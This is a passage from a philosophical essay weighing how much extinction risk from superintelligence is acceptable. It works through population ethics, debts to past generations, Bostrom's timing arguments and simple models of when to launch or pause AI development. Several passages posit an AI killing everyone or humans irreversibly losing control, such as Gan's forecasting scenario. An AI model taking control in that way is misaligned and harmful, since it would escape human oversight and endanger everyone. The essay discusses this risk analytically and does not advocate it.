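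Knutzen replies that people value understanding for itself and can share in the achievement, as a relay runner shares in a win after handing over the baton. This is a fair answer as long as somebody understands the theory. If the physicists wrote the theory down and died before anyone had read it, it is hard to see why it would be better than the lights.

Progress-value supports building superintelligence more than any other value in this section does, because superintelligence might finish projects that humans never could. Knutzen accepts that nature may be too hard for minds like ours to understand. Suppose that completing science is all that matters, that humanity has an 80% chance of completing it unaided, and that a successful superintelligence would be certain to complete it. The threshold for acceptable extinction risk is then 20%. But if humanity's unaided chance is 99%, the threshold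 is only 1%. Finishing quickly has no extra value in Knutzen's argument, and humanity may have millions of years to finish.

Knutzen accepts that this reason for avoiding extinction would no longer apply if humanity ever finished its important business. Someone who wants superintelligence to complete science within a few decades would need a different reason for wanting humans to survive after that.

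### What we owe the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard argue that dying out would wrong people who made sacrifices for future generations. In their example, Jeff will die without a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting what Michael gave up for him, and Kaczmarek and Beard think that letting humanity die out would waste our forebears' sacrifices in the same way.

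Finneron-Burns first objects to Kaczmarek and Beard's claim that people who make sacrifices entrust others with them. She argues that trust requires an agreement, and nobody can make an agreement with the dead. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping that they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they haven't betrayed my trust. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours have betrayed it, but perhaps with a good enough excuse, because giving up the kitchen would have been a sacrifice of their own.

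She also asked at what point people have done enough to make a sacrifice worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that there is no such point, since a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. What we must do depends on how much difference we could make, how much we would have to give up, and how well the duty fits what we are already disposed to do. They also hold that nobody has to give up more than the original benefactor did. This answer avoids setting an arbitrary threshold, but it means we can never fully meet the duty.

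*Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* also questions whether existence is a benefit. In reply, Kaczmarek and Beard point to the gratitude people feel towards Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped to prevent nuclear war by disobeying Soviet military orders. Many people now alive would never have existed if there had been a war, so preventing it can't have made them better off. Yet their gratitude seems perfectly appropriate. Kaczmarek and Beard think the duty is to the dead, not to possible people, and that the good lives of future people make the sacrifices worthwhile. This is a good reply, so Finneron-Burns's worry about how much we owe is the stronger of her objections.

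The liver case is less helpful when the choice is a gamble. Suppose Jeff stays sober but joins a trial of a drug that could double the time he has left or kill him. If the odds are good, Michael can hardly complain that Jeff wasted the liver. He could complain if Jeff hadn't bothered to find out the odds, or if a safer version of the drug would be ready next year. So our debts to the dead are a reason not to be careless with humanity's future, but they don't imply that we must never risk it. Some of the dead might even have wanted us to take the risk. People who gave their lives for medical research presumably hoped somebody would cure the diseases they were studying.

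### Why the living need successors

Samuel Scheffler supports his claim that people would lose heart if they knew humanity was about to end with a thought experiment. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might well give up, since nobody would be alive to benefit from it. His argument can be put like this:

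1. Many of the things people do are valuable to them partly because others will live after them.
2. If nobody lived after them, these activities would lose much of their value.
3. So imminent extinction would make the lives of people now alive go worse, even if none of them died early.

This reason doesn't depend on the happiness of future people at all. Handfield considers it the most powerful sort of reason for prolonging the species, and represents it with a simple formula. If there are *n* generations altogether, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

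w<sub>i</sub>(n) = p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>(n),

where p<sub>i</sub> stands for the goods that the generation produces and enjoys by itself, and s<sub>i</sub>(n) for the goods it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. Another generation usually increases the second term. But humanity can't last forever, so some generation has to be the last. Prolonging the species spares one generation this misfortune and creates another generation that will suffer it. Handfield concludes that the reason is mostly partial: it is strongest for the people whose own projects are in danger.

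Sudden extinction is a harder case, because if an AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to feel that their work had lost its point. Scheffler's argument applies here only if people need humanity to have a future, not just to believe it has one. They probably do. If a researcher dies happy, thinking her notes will save thousands of lives, and someone burns them that evening, most of us would think something has gone wrong for her.

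Knutzen observes that Scheffler's account favours preservation over progress, because people generally want the things they value to last. Future generations can provide most of what they need without superintelligence, so the account gives a reason for caution. But some people's projects depend on progress. A cancer researcher wants somebody to find a cure, and she might be delighted if an AI found it next year.

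### Intelligence and moral agency

Perhaps civilisation is valuable because of the intelligence behind it. If thinking and acting for reasons is valuable in itself, extinction would seem to be bad even if nobody's happiness mattered, because it would end that activity. Owen Clifton considers this argument in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025) and regretfully rejects it. Critics of utilitarianism often say that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Clifton argues that, in the same way, we have reason to help people become rational but not to create more rational people. We should teach children to think, but hardly anyone believes that a couple should have another child because that child would be able to reason.

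Clifton also discusses the objection that utilitarians can't explain why saving a utopia matters so much more than saving a dystopia, since a big enough dystopia might contain more total happiness. An appeal to rational activity faces the same objection, because people in a dystopia can reason too, and running one may require great intelligence.

These objections weaken the case for valuing superintelligence merely for the amount of intelligence it would add. If intelligence had enormous value regardless of its use, the great intelligence of an AI that killed everyone would be some consolation, but few people would find it so.

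Moral agency may be a better candidate than intelligence in general. The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), argued that our first responsibility is to make sure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. Toby Ord makes a similar point in a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes. Humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and if they disappeared, so would any push towards what is best or just. Put together, the argument is:

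1. As far as we know, humans are the only moral agents.
2. Without moral agents, nobody could recognise what is wrong with the world or try to improve it.
3. So moral agents have a special duty to make sure that there continue to be some.

Knutzen would object that moral goals matter only if there are going to be people. An empty world contains no injustice for anyone to put right, just as a town with no buildings doesn't need a fire brigade. But the world wouldn't be empty. Animals would still suffer from hunger and disease, and no one would ever be able to help them. Against this, humans farm and kill animals in vast numbers, so the value of keeping moral agents around depends a good deal on whether they will behave better in future. If we are optimistic about that, moral agency works like Frick's final value. It would exist with or without superintelligence but not after extinction, which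 lowers the acceptable-risk threshold. (The conclusion could change if AIs became moral agents.)

### Do these values add anything to welfare?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we would do better without most of these values. He compares "additional value views", including those of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, with the simpler view that the value of humanity's future is just the total value of the lives in it.

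Imagine a future in which people exist indefinitely and every life is barely worth living. Nearly everyone discussed here would think it better than extinction. Now change the lives one at a time, so that each goes from slightly good to slightly bad. By the end every life is barely *not* worth living, and Fanciullo expects most people to think that extinction would be better. Somewhere along the way, survival must have stopped being better than extinction. If only welfare matters, this happens when the good and bad lives balance exactly. Fanciullo asks where it happens if humanity has final value as well:

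- It might happen at the same point or one life later. Then humanity's final value hardly ever makes a difference, because it matters only when the good and bad lives balance exactly.
- It might happen well after that point. Then somebody has to say how many extra bad lives humanity's final value can outweigh, and Fanciullo can't see any principled way to choose a number.

One could reply that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Derek Parfit similarly said that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper from Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. Fanciullo answers that this only moves the problem, since there must still be a first future that is definitely worse than extinction.

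The trouble with this argument is that it applies equally to almost any two values. Nobody can say exactly how many minutes of toothache would cancel out a good concert, but it doesn't follow that toothaches or concerts don't matter. The welfare view requires the same kind of judgement to decide which lives are barely worth living. Fanciullo admits that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false, because the right weights might exist even if we can't discover them.

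In a later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo distinguishes views on which humanity has final value outright from views on which its final value is conditional. He finds that many conditional views avoid the recent criticisms entirely, though they face a challenge of their own. A conditional view might be that humanity has final value only while people's lives are good enough. Friendship may be similar, since it can be one of the best things in life but isn't worth much when the friends make each other miserable.

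Fanciullo objected earlier to views of this sort that humanity's final value would hardly ever decide whether survival is better than extinction. But people considering building superintelligence are choosing how much risk to take, rather than choosing between certain survival and certain extinction, and the size of the value matters a great deal to that choice. Survival was already better than extinction before we added 100 units for humanity's existence, yet adding them lowered the acceptable-risk threshold from 33% to 20%.

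### "We've had a good run"

People sometimes react to the thought of extinction by saying that humanity has had a good run. This can be just a way of cheering oneself up, but it can also be an argument for taking the risk:

1. Humanity has already achieved wonderful things.
2. Nothing that happens later can make it true that it never achieved them.
3. So extinction can't take away what humanity has already achieved.
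4. So less is at stake in the gamble than it seems.

This argument has a lot of merit. Premise 2 is true. If everyone died tomorrow, it would still be true that Shakespeare wrote *King Lear* and that doctors eradicated smallpox. Handfield is also right that the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later, since the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years and the stars will eventually go out. And there may be no particular length of time that a species ought to last. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Handfield quotes, points out that the tragedy of a person dying young has no obvious equivalent for a species, since a species' old age is just the last part of its existence, whenever that comes.

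Some would even say that it is good to stop at the top. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick, because Ali was so much worse than in his prime, even though he did well by most boxers' standards. On this view, if civilisation has passed its peak, it might be better for it to end.

The argument goes wrong at the last step. Past achievements are safe whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, so they can't be a reason for or against building it. If everything humanity has done so far is worth 1,000 units, and we add this to each outcome in the original example, extinction is worth 1,000, the world without superintelligence 1,100 and the world after a success 1,150. Extinction now looks like a loss of 100 units out of 1,100, or about 9%, instead of the loss of everything. But the acceptable-risk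 threshold is still one in three, because the amounts that could be gained or lost haven't changed.

Mozart died at 35. His death could not undo the operas he had already written, but that would have been no defence for someone who had poisoned him. The same reasoning applies to the eight billion people alive today, most of whom are in the middle of their lives.

The argument also undermines the usual reason for taking the risk. If humanity has already done so much that losing the future would hardly matter, then a better future can't matter much either, and there is little reason to want superintelligence. Someone who accepts the argument and still supports taking the risk would have to consider humanity's past sufficient when thinking about extinction but not when thinking about what AI could do.

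As for Ali's view, it is hard to believe that civilisation is past its best. Knutzen notes that our species is about 300,000 years old, but that farming began only about 12,000 years ago and quantum mechanics about a century ago. Handfield does think a time will come when it would be better for humanity to end, but only when the conditions facing *all* later generations will be unrelentingly grim. He says that even ten or twenty generations of hardship wouldn't be enough, because the people after them might flourish.

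### Why a bigger replacement may not be enough

In the original gamble, building superintelligence had an expected value of 135, against 100 for a world without it, so someone who wants as much value as possible will build it. A conservative in Cohen's sense will notice that the 100 consists of particular people, friendships, languages and cities that already exist, while the 135 is an average across possible outcomes and doesn't describe any one of them. If the gamble fails, these particular things will be gone, and the fact that something better was likely to replace them won't make up for the loss.

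Cohen's conservatism is about how to treat valuable things, not how much value to produce, so it doesn't really involve adding up value. But we can still use numbers to illustrate its effect roughly. Suppose preserving what exists is worth 100 on top of welfare. If superintelligence would preserve all of it, the threshold is 20%, as it was when we gave humanity's existence the same weight. But superintelligence could transform the world so thoroughly that many existing ways of life disappeared, even if everybody survived and was happier.

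| Share of existing valuable things that survives a success | Value without superintelligence | Value after success | Acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 250 | 20% |
| Four-fifths | 200 | 230 | 13% |
| Half | 200 | 200 | 0% |

In the last row, the improvement in welfare only just offsets the losses that success itself would cause, so it justifies no risk of extinction.

A conservative can accept some exchanges. As Handfield points out, Cohen admitted that other reasons could outweigh the reason to keep what we have. If success were worth 1,000 in welfare instead of 150, a conservative who gave existing things an extra 100 would have a threshold of about 82%, assuming success preserved all of them. Anyone who thinks conservatism rules out the gamble however valuable success would be must either give existing things far more weight or deny that this kind of success can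 compensate for losing them.

Existing things are also already in danger. People are dying, languages are disappearing, and a nuclear war could destroy most of what a conservative wants to keep. Bostrom's heart patient risks surgery to keep the life he has, not to get a better one, and a conservative could agree with him. Jonas similarly thought that a leader might rightly risk everything to save a nation from destruction, but that nobody may risk humanity's existence for the sake of a glorious future. A conservative could accept some risk for an AI that cured ageing, because it would save people he already values. It is much harder to justify risking those same people for the sake of a larger and more splendid civilisation that would replace them.

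## How do future generations change the answer?

A conservative in Cohen's sense wants to protect people and things that already exist. But if humanity survives, most of the people who ever live may not have been born yet, and what happens with superintelligence could determine whether they ever are. Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, is notoriously hard because every theory so far implies something that most people find difficult to believe. Mogensen (2023) therefore considers a range of theories in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* rather than relying on one. The choice of theory matters a great deal for whether to build superintelligence at all, but often matters less for whether to wait.

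### The total view

On the total view, a happy life adds as much value if it begins in a thousand years as if it begins tomorrow. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future without superintelligence is worth 1, and a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100, because far more people would live and they would live better. Suppose also that building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of extinction, while building it after fifty years of safety work carries a 1% chance.

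| Option | Chance of extinction from AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 1 |
| Now | 10% | 0.90 × 100 = 90 |
| Later | 1% | 0.99 × 100 = 99 |

The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 99% if the only alternative is never building superintelligence, but 1% if the alternative is building it fifty years later. As before, the thresholds differ so much because never building it would lose almost all the benefit, while waiting would lose hardly any.

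The best-known objection to the total view is what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 have twice as much, so on the total view their world is better, even though each of their lives is barely worth living. Parfit imagined lives with no suffering and nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". For someone who finds this repugnant, a large total of future wellbeing is a poor reason to risk eight billion lives if it comes from an immense number of barely contented minds running on computers.

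Mogensen points out that human survival may itself involve a choice of this kind. Land vertebrate species have declined in number by an average of 28% over forty years, largely because of people. If humans died out and left the rest of nature alone, there might be many more wild animals, with lives that are short and hard but perhaps just worth living. A total theorist has to count them before concluding that human extinction would be a loss. (An AI that took over the planet for its own purposes might leave no more room for animals than for us.)

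One way to keep the total view while avoiding the repugnant conclusion is to rank some goods above others. Perhaps no amount of mild pleasure can make up for the loss of understanding, art and love. On this version, a future is only as good as its share of these higher goods, however many people it contains.

### Astronomical waste

The figure of 100 is low by the standards of this literature. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the stars. Our galaxy belongs to the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, and humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives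 a second.

This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion:

1. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that spreads among them could last about as long.
2. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent is a matter of years or decades.
3. If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of extra risk costs as much, on average, as losing ten million years of it.
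4. So on the total view, almost any reduction in the risk is worth almost any realistic delay.

In the three-option example, waiting fifty years cuts the risk by nine percentage points. Bostrom estimates that a one-point cut is worth a delay of 10 million years, so by his estimate this one would be worth a delay of 90 million years.

If faster AI development raises the risk of extinction, concern for how many galaxies humanity can reach favours waiting. Some enthusiasts for rapid development disagree, arguing that the expansion of the universe puts another galaxy out of reach with each year of delay. But extinction could deprive humanity of all of them. If a billion galaxies are still within reach, waiting fifty years loses fifty, while an extra nine percentage points of extinction risk loses 90 million on average.

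Bostrom's argument works only if the far future counts for nearly as much as the present and humanity's future is long. If background risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only ten years, rather than ten million. Toby Ord, whom Mogensen quotes, thinks humanity now faces "an unsustainable level of risk" that will end within a few centuries, because people will either bring it under control or die out. The astronomical numbers depend on people bringing it under control. If that requires superintelligence, delaying superintelligence is dangerous too.

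### When waiting stops paying

A simple model gives an answer to how long a total theorist should wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) credits the model's central condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom's recent work on timing.

In Binder's model, humanity runs a background risk *h* of extinction each year. People can launch superintelligence at any time. It kills everyone with probability *p*; otherwise, it ends the background risk and humanity reaches a good future. Safety research reduces *p* by a proportion *r* each year. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the good future.

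Consider waiting one more year. Safety research lowers the risk from AI by *rp*. But there is a chance *h* that something else kills everyone first, which makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well, and the probability of that is 1 − *p*. So waiting is worthwhile as long as

*rp* > *h*(1 − *p*).

Once the two sides are equal, it is time to launch. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

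Calculus gives the same answer. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk from AI today, the chance of a good future after waiting *t* years is e<sup>−*ht*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>). This chance is highest when the risk from AI, *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and AI risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk from AI reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the risk today is 10%, it will reach that level in 23 years.

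| Years of waiting | Risk from AI at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 23 | 1% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 92 | 0.001% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The last row shows the drawback of waiting until the risk is negligible. After 92 years the AI is almost perfectly safe, but so much else could have gone wrong by then that launching on the first day would have been nearly as good for humanity.

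The three-option example left out background risk, the chance of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the fifty years is about 95%, and the later option is worth 94 rather than 99. It is still better than building now, unless the background risk over the whole fifty years is above about 9%.

The answer depends on the estimate of *h*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together, and puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. If those were the only dangers, people should wait until the risk from AI was about 0.01%. Ord puts the chance that engineered pandemics will destroy humanity's future this century at about one in thirty, which would raise the launch point to roughly 0.3%. Background risk would have to be about 1.1% a year to justify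 launching at 10%. That amounts to a two-in-three chance of extinction within a century, and hardly anyone thinks the world is that dangerous without AI.

So the better argument for haste is that *r* may be small. With a background risk of 0.1%, launching at a 10% risk is right if safety research reduces that risk by less than about 0.9% a year. Someone could believe this if they think that safety research has run out of ideas, or that researchers can't learn much more until they can study the dangerous system itself.

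The model also implies that safety research can make extinction more likely, depending on who decides when to launch. A government that fears defeat in war may care about its own survival rather than humanity's, and may think it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year. In the model, that government should launch once the risk from AI falls to 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 1%. Suppose researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, and the government launches. If it would otherwise have waited until the risk was much lower, the technique has made extinction more likely.

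Binder's AI is harmless until someone launches it. Gan drops this assumption, and distinguishes the danger of running the current model from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes only the danger from training. An extra month of it pays when

(protection learned in the month) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of standing still for the month).

Gan applies this to a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything in eighteen months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control along the way. Gan assumes that safety research is productive enough for a year's pause at the start to reduce this chance to 40%. Under these assumptions, a month's pause is most valuable at the beginning, and after about sixteen months it does more harm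 than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and there is little left to protect against. But stronger models might make safety research more productive, which would be a reason to pause later. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If it provides none, a pause only prolongs the danger.

### Average and critical-level views

The 100 in the example could come from more lives or from better ones. This makes no difference on the total view, but it does on other views. Suppose a future without superintelligence would have 100 trillion people, each with a wellbeing of 10, while a future with safe superintelligence would have 5,000 trillion, each with a wellbeing of 20. Total wellbeing would be 100 times higher in the second future, as before.

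On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. If we average over everyone who ever lives, extinction doesn't bring the average down to zero, because past people have already had their lives. If their average wellbeing was 5, for example, the overall average would stay at about 5 if humanity went extinct now.

On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some critical level. To value a population, we subtract that level from each person's wellbeing and add up the results. The total view is the special case in which the critical level is zero.

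| View | Never | Now | Later | Threshold against never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 90 | 99 | 99% |
| Average | 10 | 18.5 | 19.85 | 67% |
| Critical level of 5 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 74.25 | 99.3% |
| Critical level of 15 | −0.5 | 22.5 | 24.75 | any risk |

The figures in different rows aren't comparable. On the average view, the extra trillions count only through their effect on the average, so they justify less risk. With a critical level of 15, a future without superintelligence is worse than extinction because it is full of people whose lives fall below that level. Someone who believed that would prefer any gamble to never building superintelligence. But in every row, building later is better than building now, and the threshold against building later is 1%. Building now and building later lead to either the same good future or the same extinction, and waiting makes the good future more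 likely. A fifty-year wait is too short to noticeably change a total or an average over so many lives.

The average view faces an objection that most philosophers regard as decisive. Parfit imagined a world where sadistic tyrants torture nearly everyone. If people there had children whom the tyrants would torture slightly less, average wellbeing would rise, so on the average view it would be better to have them. But when Mogensen and colleagues showed the public concrete populations of this sort, people tended to agree that adding the slightly less miserable people was good, though they tended to say it was bad when asked in the abstract. The average view also has the odd implication that the value of our future, and so whether we should build AI, depends on past lives we can't affect. If wild animals, including dinosaurs, count and most of them have had miserable lives, the average so far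 is negative, and adding rather miserable humans could improve it.

Some philosophers prefer a compromise called a variable-value theory, on which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. The theory behaves like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large, so it has the average view's problems if the future is populous.

Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion because they count adding lives that are barely worth living as making the world worse. For the same reason, they can imply that it is better to create one person in agony than a hundred people who are glad to be alive. If the critical level is 10, adding a hundred people with a wellbeing of 9 counts as a loss of 100, while adding one person in agony, with a wellbeing of −50, counts as a loss of only 60.

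AI could make this a practical matter. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted an economy of copied human minds in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. Mogensen notes that such brief lives would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A future that is very good on the total view could therefore be a catastrophe on a critical-level view, even if every copy enjoyed its life.

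### Is it neutral to add happy people?

Many people reject all these views because they agree with Frick that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This intuition of neutrality is attractive, since hardly anyone thinks that a couple who decide against a third child have deprived the world of something.

A defender of neutrality should say that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it equally good either, much as Parfit thought about Einstein and Bach. To see why "neutral" can't mean "equally good", suppose Ann exists with a wellbeing of 5, and we could add Ben with a wellbeing of either 5 or 6. If both additions left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, but it is plainly better for Ben to have 6.

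The philosopher John Broome objected that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can swallow up good and bad things that ought to count. Mogensen's example shows how. Suppose Ann, who is alive today, would have a wellbeing of 5 if an AI killed everyone next year and 6 if it didn't. Ben is a possible future person.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | never exists |
| Survival | 6 | 1 |
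| Survival with more equality | 5 | 5 |

The argument goes like this:

1. The third outcome differs from extinction only in that Ben exists, so by neutrality it isn't better than extinction.
2. The third outcome is better than the second, because the same people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally.
3. If the second outcome were better than extinction, the third would be as well, which contradicts the first step.
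4. So the second outcome isn't better than extinction.

This is very hard to accept. Ann is better off if humanity survives, and Ben's existence is supposed to be neutral, yet Ann's gain no longer counts. The same reasoning applies to losses. If Ann drops from 5 to 4 and we add Ben at 4, the result isn't worse than Ann alone at 5.

Frick tries to avoid such results by making the ranking of outcomes depend on which of them are available to choose. Mogensen replies that the outcomes might come about without anyone choosing them, and that it is strange for their ranking to change merely because someone can choose between them. This seems right, so someone who wants to keep neutrality probably has to accept that it is greedy.

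Greedy neutrality gives little help in choosing among the three options. Each would lead to a different set of people, so perhaps none is better than any other. A believer in neutrality could instead consider only what is better for people now alive. This makes the case against waiting much stronger, because most of today's adults would die before the fifty years were up.

A related view, the asymmetry, combines neutrality about happy lives with the belief that miserable lives make the world worse. Beard and Kaczmarek objected to Frick that such a view can make extinction better than survival, but Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow. If Ben and Cal, each with a wellbeing of 1, are added to a world containing only Ann, neutrality implies that the result isn't worse. Lowering Ben's wellbeing to −1 and raising Cal's to 5 is surely an improvement on the whole. So a world with one more miserable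 person and one more happy person isn't worse than Ann's world.

The same reasoning works against David Benatar's argument that it is always better never to exist. He grants that a life of mild pleasure with no pain would be no worse than never existing. But most of us would swap such a life for one with great joy and a little pain. If the second life is better than the first, it can't be worse than never existing.

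### Might the future be worse than nothing?

Mogensen's argument helps only if there are enough happy lives to outweigh the miserable ones. If the future will contain more suffering than happiness, extinction may be better than survival on the total view too.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if the present world spread across space. Most people seem glad to be alive, but for every human there are about ten thousand wild vertebrates and at least a hundred million insects and spiders. Many of these animals die painfully soon after birth. Over 90% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives worse than not living at all. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weighted each animal by its number of neurons, they found that the future would be good overall. When they used the square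 root of that number, which gives small brains relatively more weight, they found that it would be bad. Nobody knows which weighting is right, so we can't learn much from this method.

They put more trust in a different argument:

1. Powerful future agents will shape the world to suit their preferences.
2. They will probably value some of what we value, along with things to which we are indifferent.
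3. They are very unlikely to want exactly what we think bad.
4. So the future is likely to contain more good than bad.

This is a decent argument against a future run by sadists, but the main worry is indifference. Factory farmers want cheap meat, and the chickens' suffering is a by-product. If future people, or their AIs, found it useful to run trillions of digital minds and didn't care how those minds felt, the result could be vast suffering that nobody wanted. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are aware of this problem, but they think that concern for other beings will continue to widen and that better technology will make kindness easier. Both are reasonable hopes.

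Another hope is that if humanity survives, wiser people can decide later whether it should spread into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option has little value, because the worst futures are those with cruel or indifferent people in charge, who wouldn't use it well. They judge that preventing extinction is positive on most views on which only consequences matter, though close to neutral on some. Parfit was more tentative, saying only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

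The ranking of the three options depends on whether the average value of the future is positive or negative. Suppose that superintelligence that does what its makers want has an 80% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 20% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −500. The average is −20. Never building is then worth 1, building now is worth 0.9 × −20 = −18, and building later is worth 0.99 × −20 = −19.8. This reverses the order, and building later becomes the worst option because it is less likely than building now to kill everyone before the bad future can arrive.

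People who give suffering extra weight will reach negative numbers more easily. That doesn't mean they should support reckless AI development, because in this example never building AI is the best option and kills no one. If the probability of the terrible future fell from 20% to 5%, the average would be 70 and the options would return to their original order. So someone who is unsure whether the future's value is positive or negative has a strong reason to work on improving the future before, or instead of, ensuring that there is one.

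### A better future or a safer one?

In 2025 this became a lively dispute among people who try to do good for the long term. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of a series by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a future worth roughly nothing. Flourishing is how good the future will be if we avoid that outcome, as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve.

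MacAskill suggests an 80% chance that we survive and, if we do, a future with 10% of the value of the best possible one, since even a future that seemed wonderful to us might fall far short of the best. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible without reducing the risk would raise it to 80%. Increasing the future's value if we survive from 10% to 12.5% of the maximum would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk.

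Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds an argument that saving the world may be worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% flourishing, or badly run, with a 38% risk and 1% flourishing. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. Its expected flourishing is then 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across the two cases.

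The arithmetic correctly shows how much room there is for improvement, but it doesn't show how much improvement anyone can bring about, which MacAskill regards as the weakest part of the case. People can stockpile masks or fund AI safety research without global agreement, while decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space may need international law. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* he also concedes that the argument gets much weaker as the risk of catastrophe rises. With flourishing at 10%, the two problems are equally large when the risk reaches 90%.

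Participants in *Discussion Thread*, part of a 2025 debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, debated whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. Several favoured preventing extinction for MacAskill's own reason, that nobody knows how to improve the far future. One pointed out that extinction is among the very few events whose effects would certainly last. Others thought the future would be bad on average, so preventing extinction would only increase the harm. The organisers had defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, and one participant complained that this definition wouldn't cover an AI that killed every human but survived itself.

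For a decision about superintelligence, the two aims are less separate than the debate suggests, because waiting can affect both. If people used the fifty years to work out how to treat digital minds and how to stop anyone from seizing power, the good future might be worth 125 rather than 100. Building later would then be worth about 124, which is better than building even a perfectly safe superintelligence today, at 100. But if a dictatorship gained control of AI during the wait and reduced the value of the future to 90, building later would be worth 89.1, slightly less than taking the 10% risk now.

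## If only people now alive count, how much risk is worth taking?

In 2003 Bostrom argued that, on the total view, almost any cut in the risk of extinction is worth almost any realistic delay. His February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts only people now alive. In many of his cases, they do best to accept an extinction risk of around 20%, and in a few extreme cases, a risk above 90%.

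The basic idea predates the 2026 paper. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive today may die this century and advanced technology might save them. The 2026 paper works out how fast to proceed and how much risk to accept.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares developing AI to risky heart surgery. Opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, but he thinks this is the wrong comparison because a roulette player was in no danger until he picked up the gun. The heart patient has perhaps several months to live, and his small daily chance of dying adds up. The operation could kill him immediately or give him many more years in better health. Whether and when to have it depends on how much he dislikes risk, how impatient he is, whether a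 more skilful surgeon will be available later, and how much better he would feel afterwards, and Bostrom models each of these factors.

His reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that if nobody builds superintelligence everyone dies, makes the same point. Put as an argument, it goes:

1. Without superintelligence, nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades.
2. A successful superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, and let them live far longer.
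3. Only what happens to people now alive counts.
4. So we should accept a risk of extinction if it is small enough that their lives would still be longer or better on average.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3. Everyone alive is going to die, but humanity isn't, because people have children. The patient is therefore a poor model for the species, though a good one for each of us. On a strictly person-affecting view this difference doesn't matter, since the children who would have replaced us don't count until they exist.

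### Now or never

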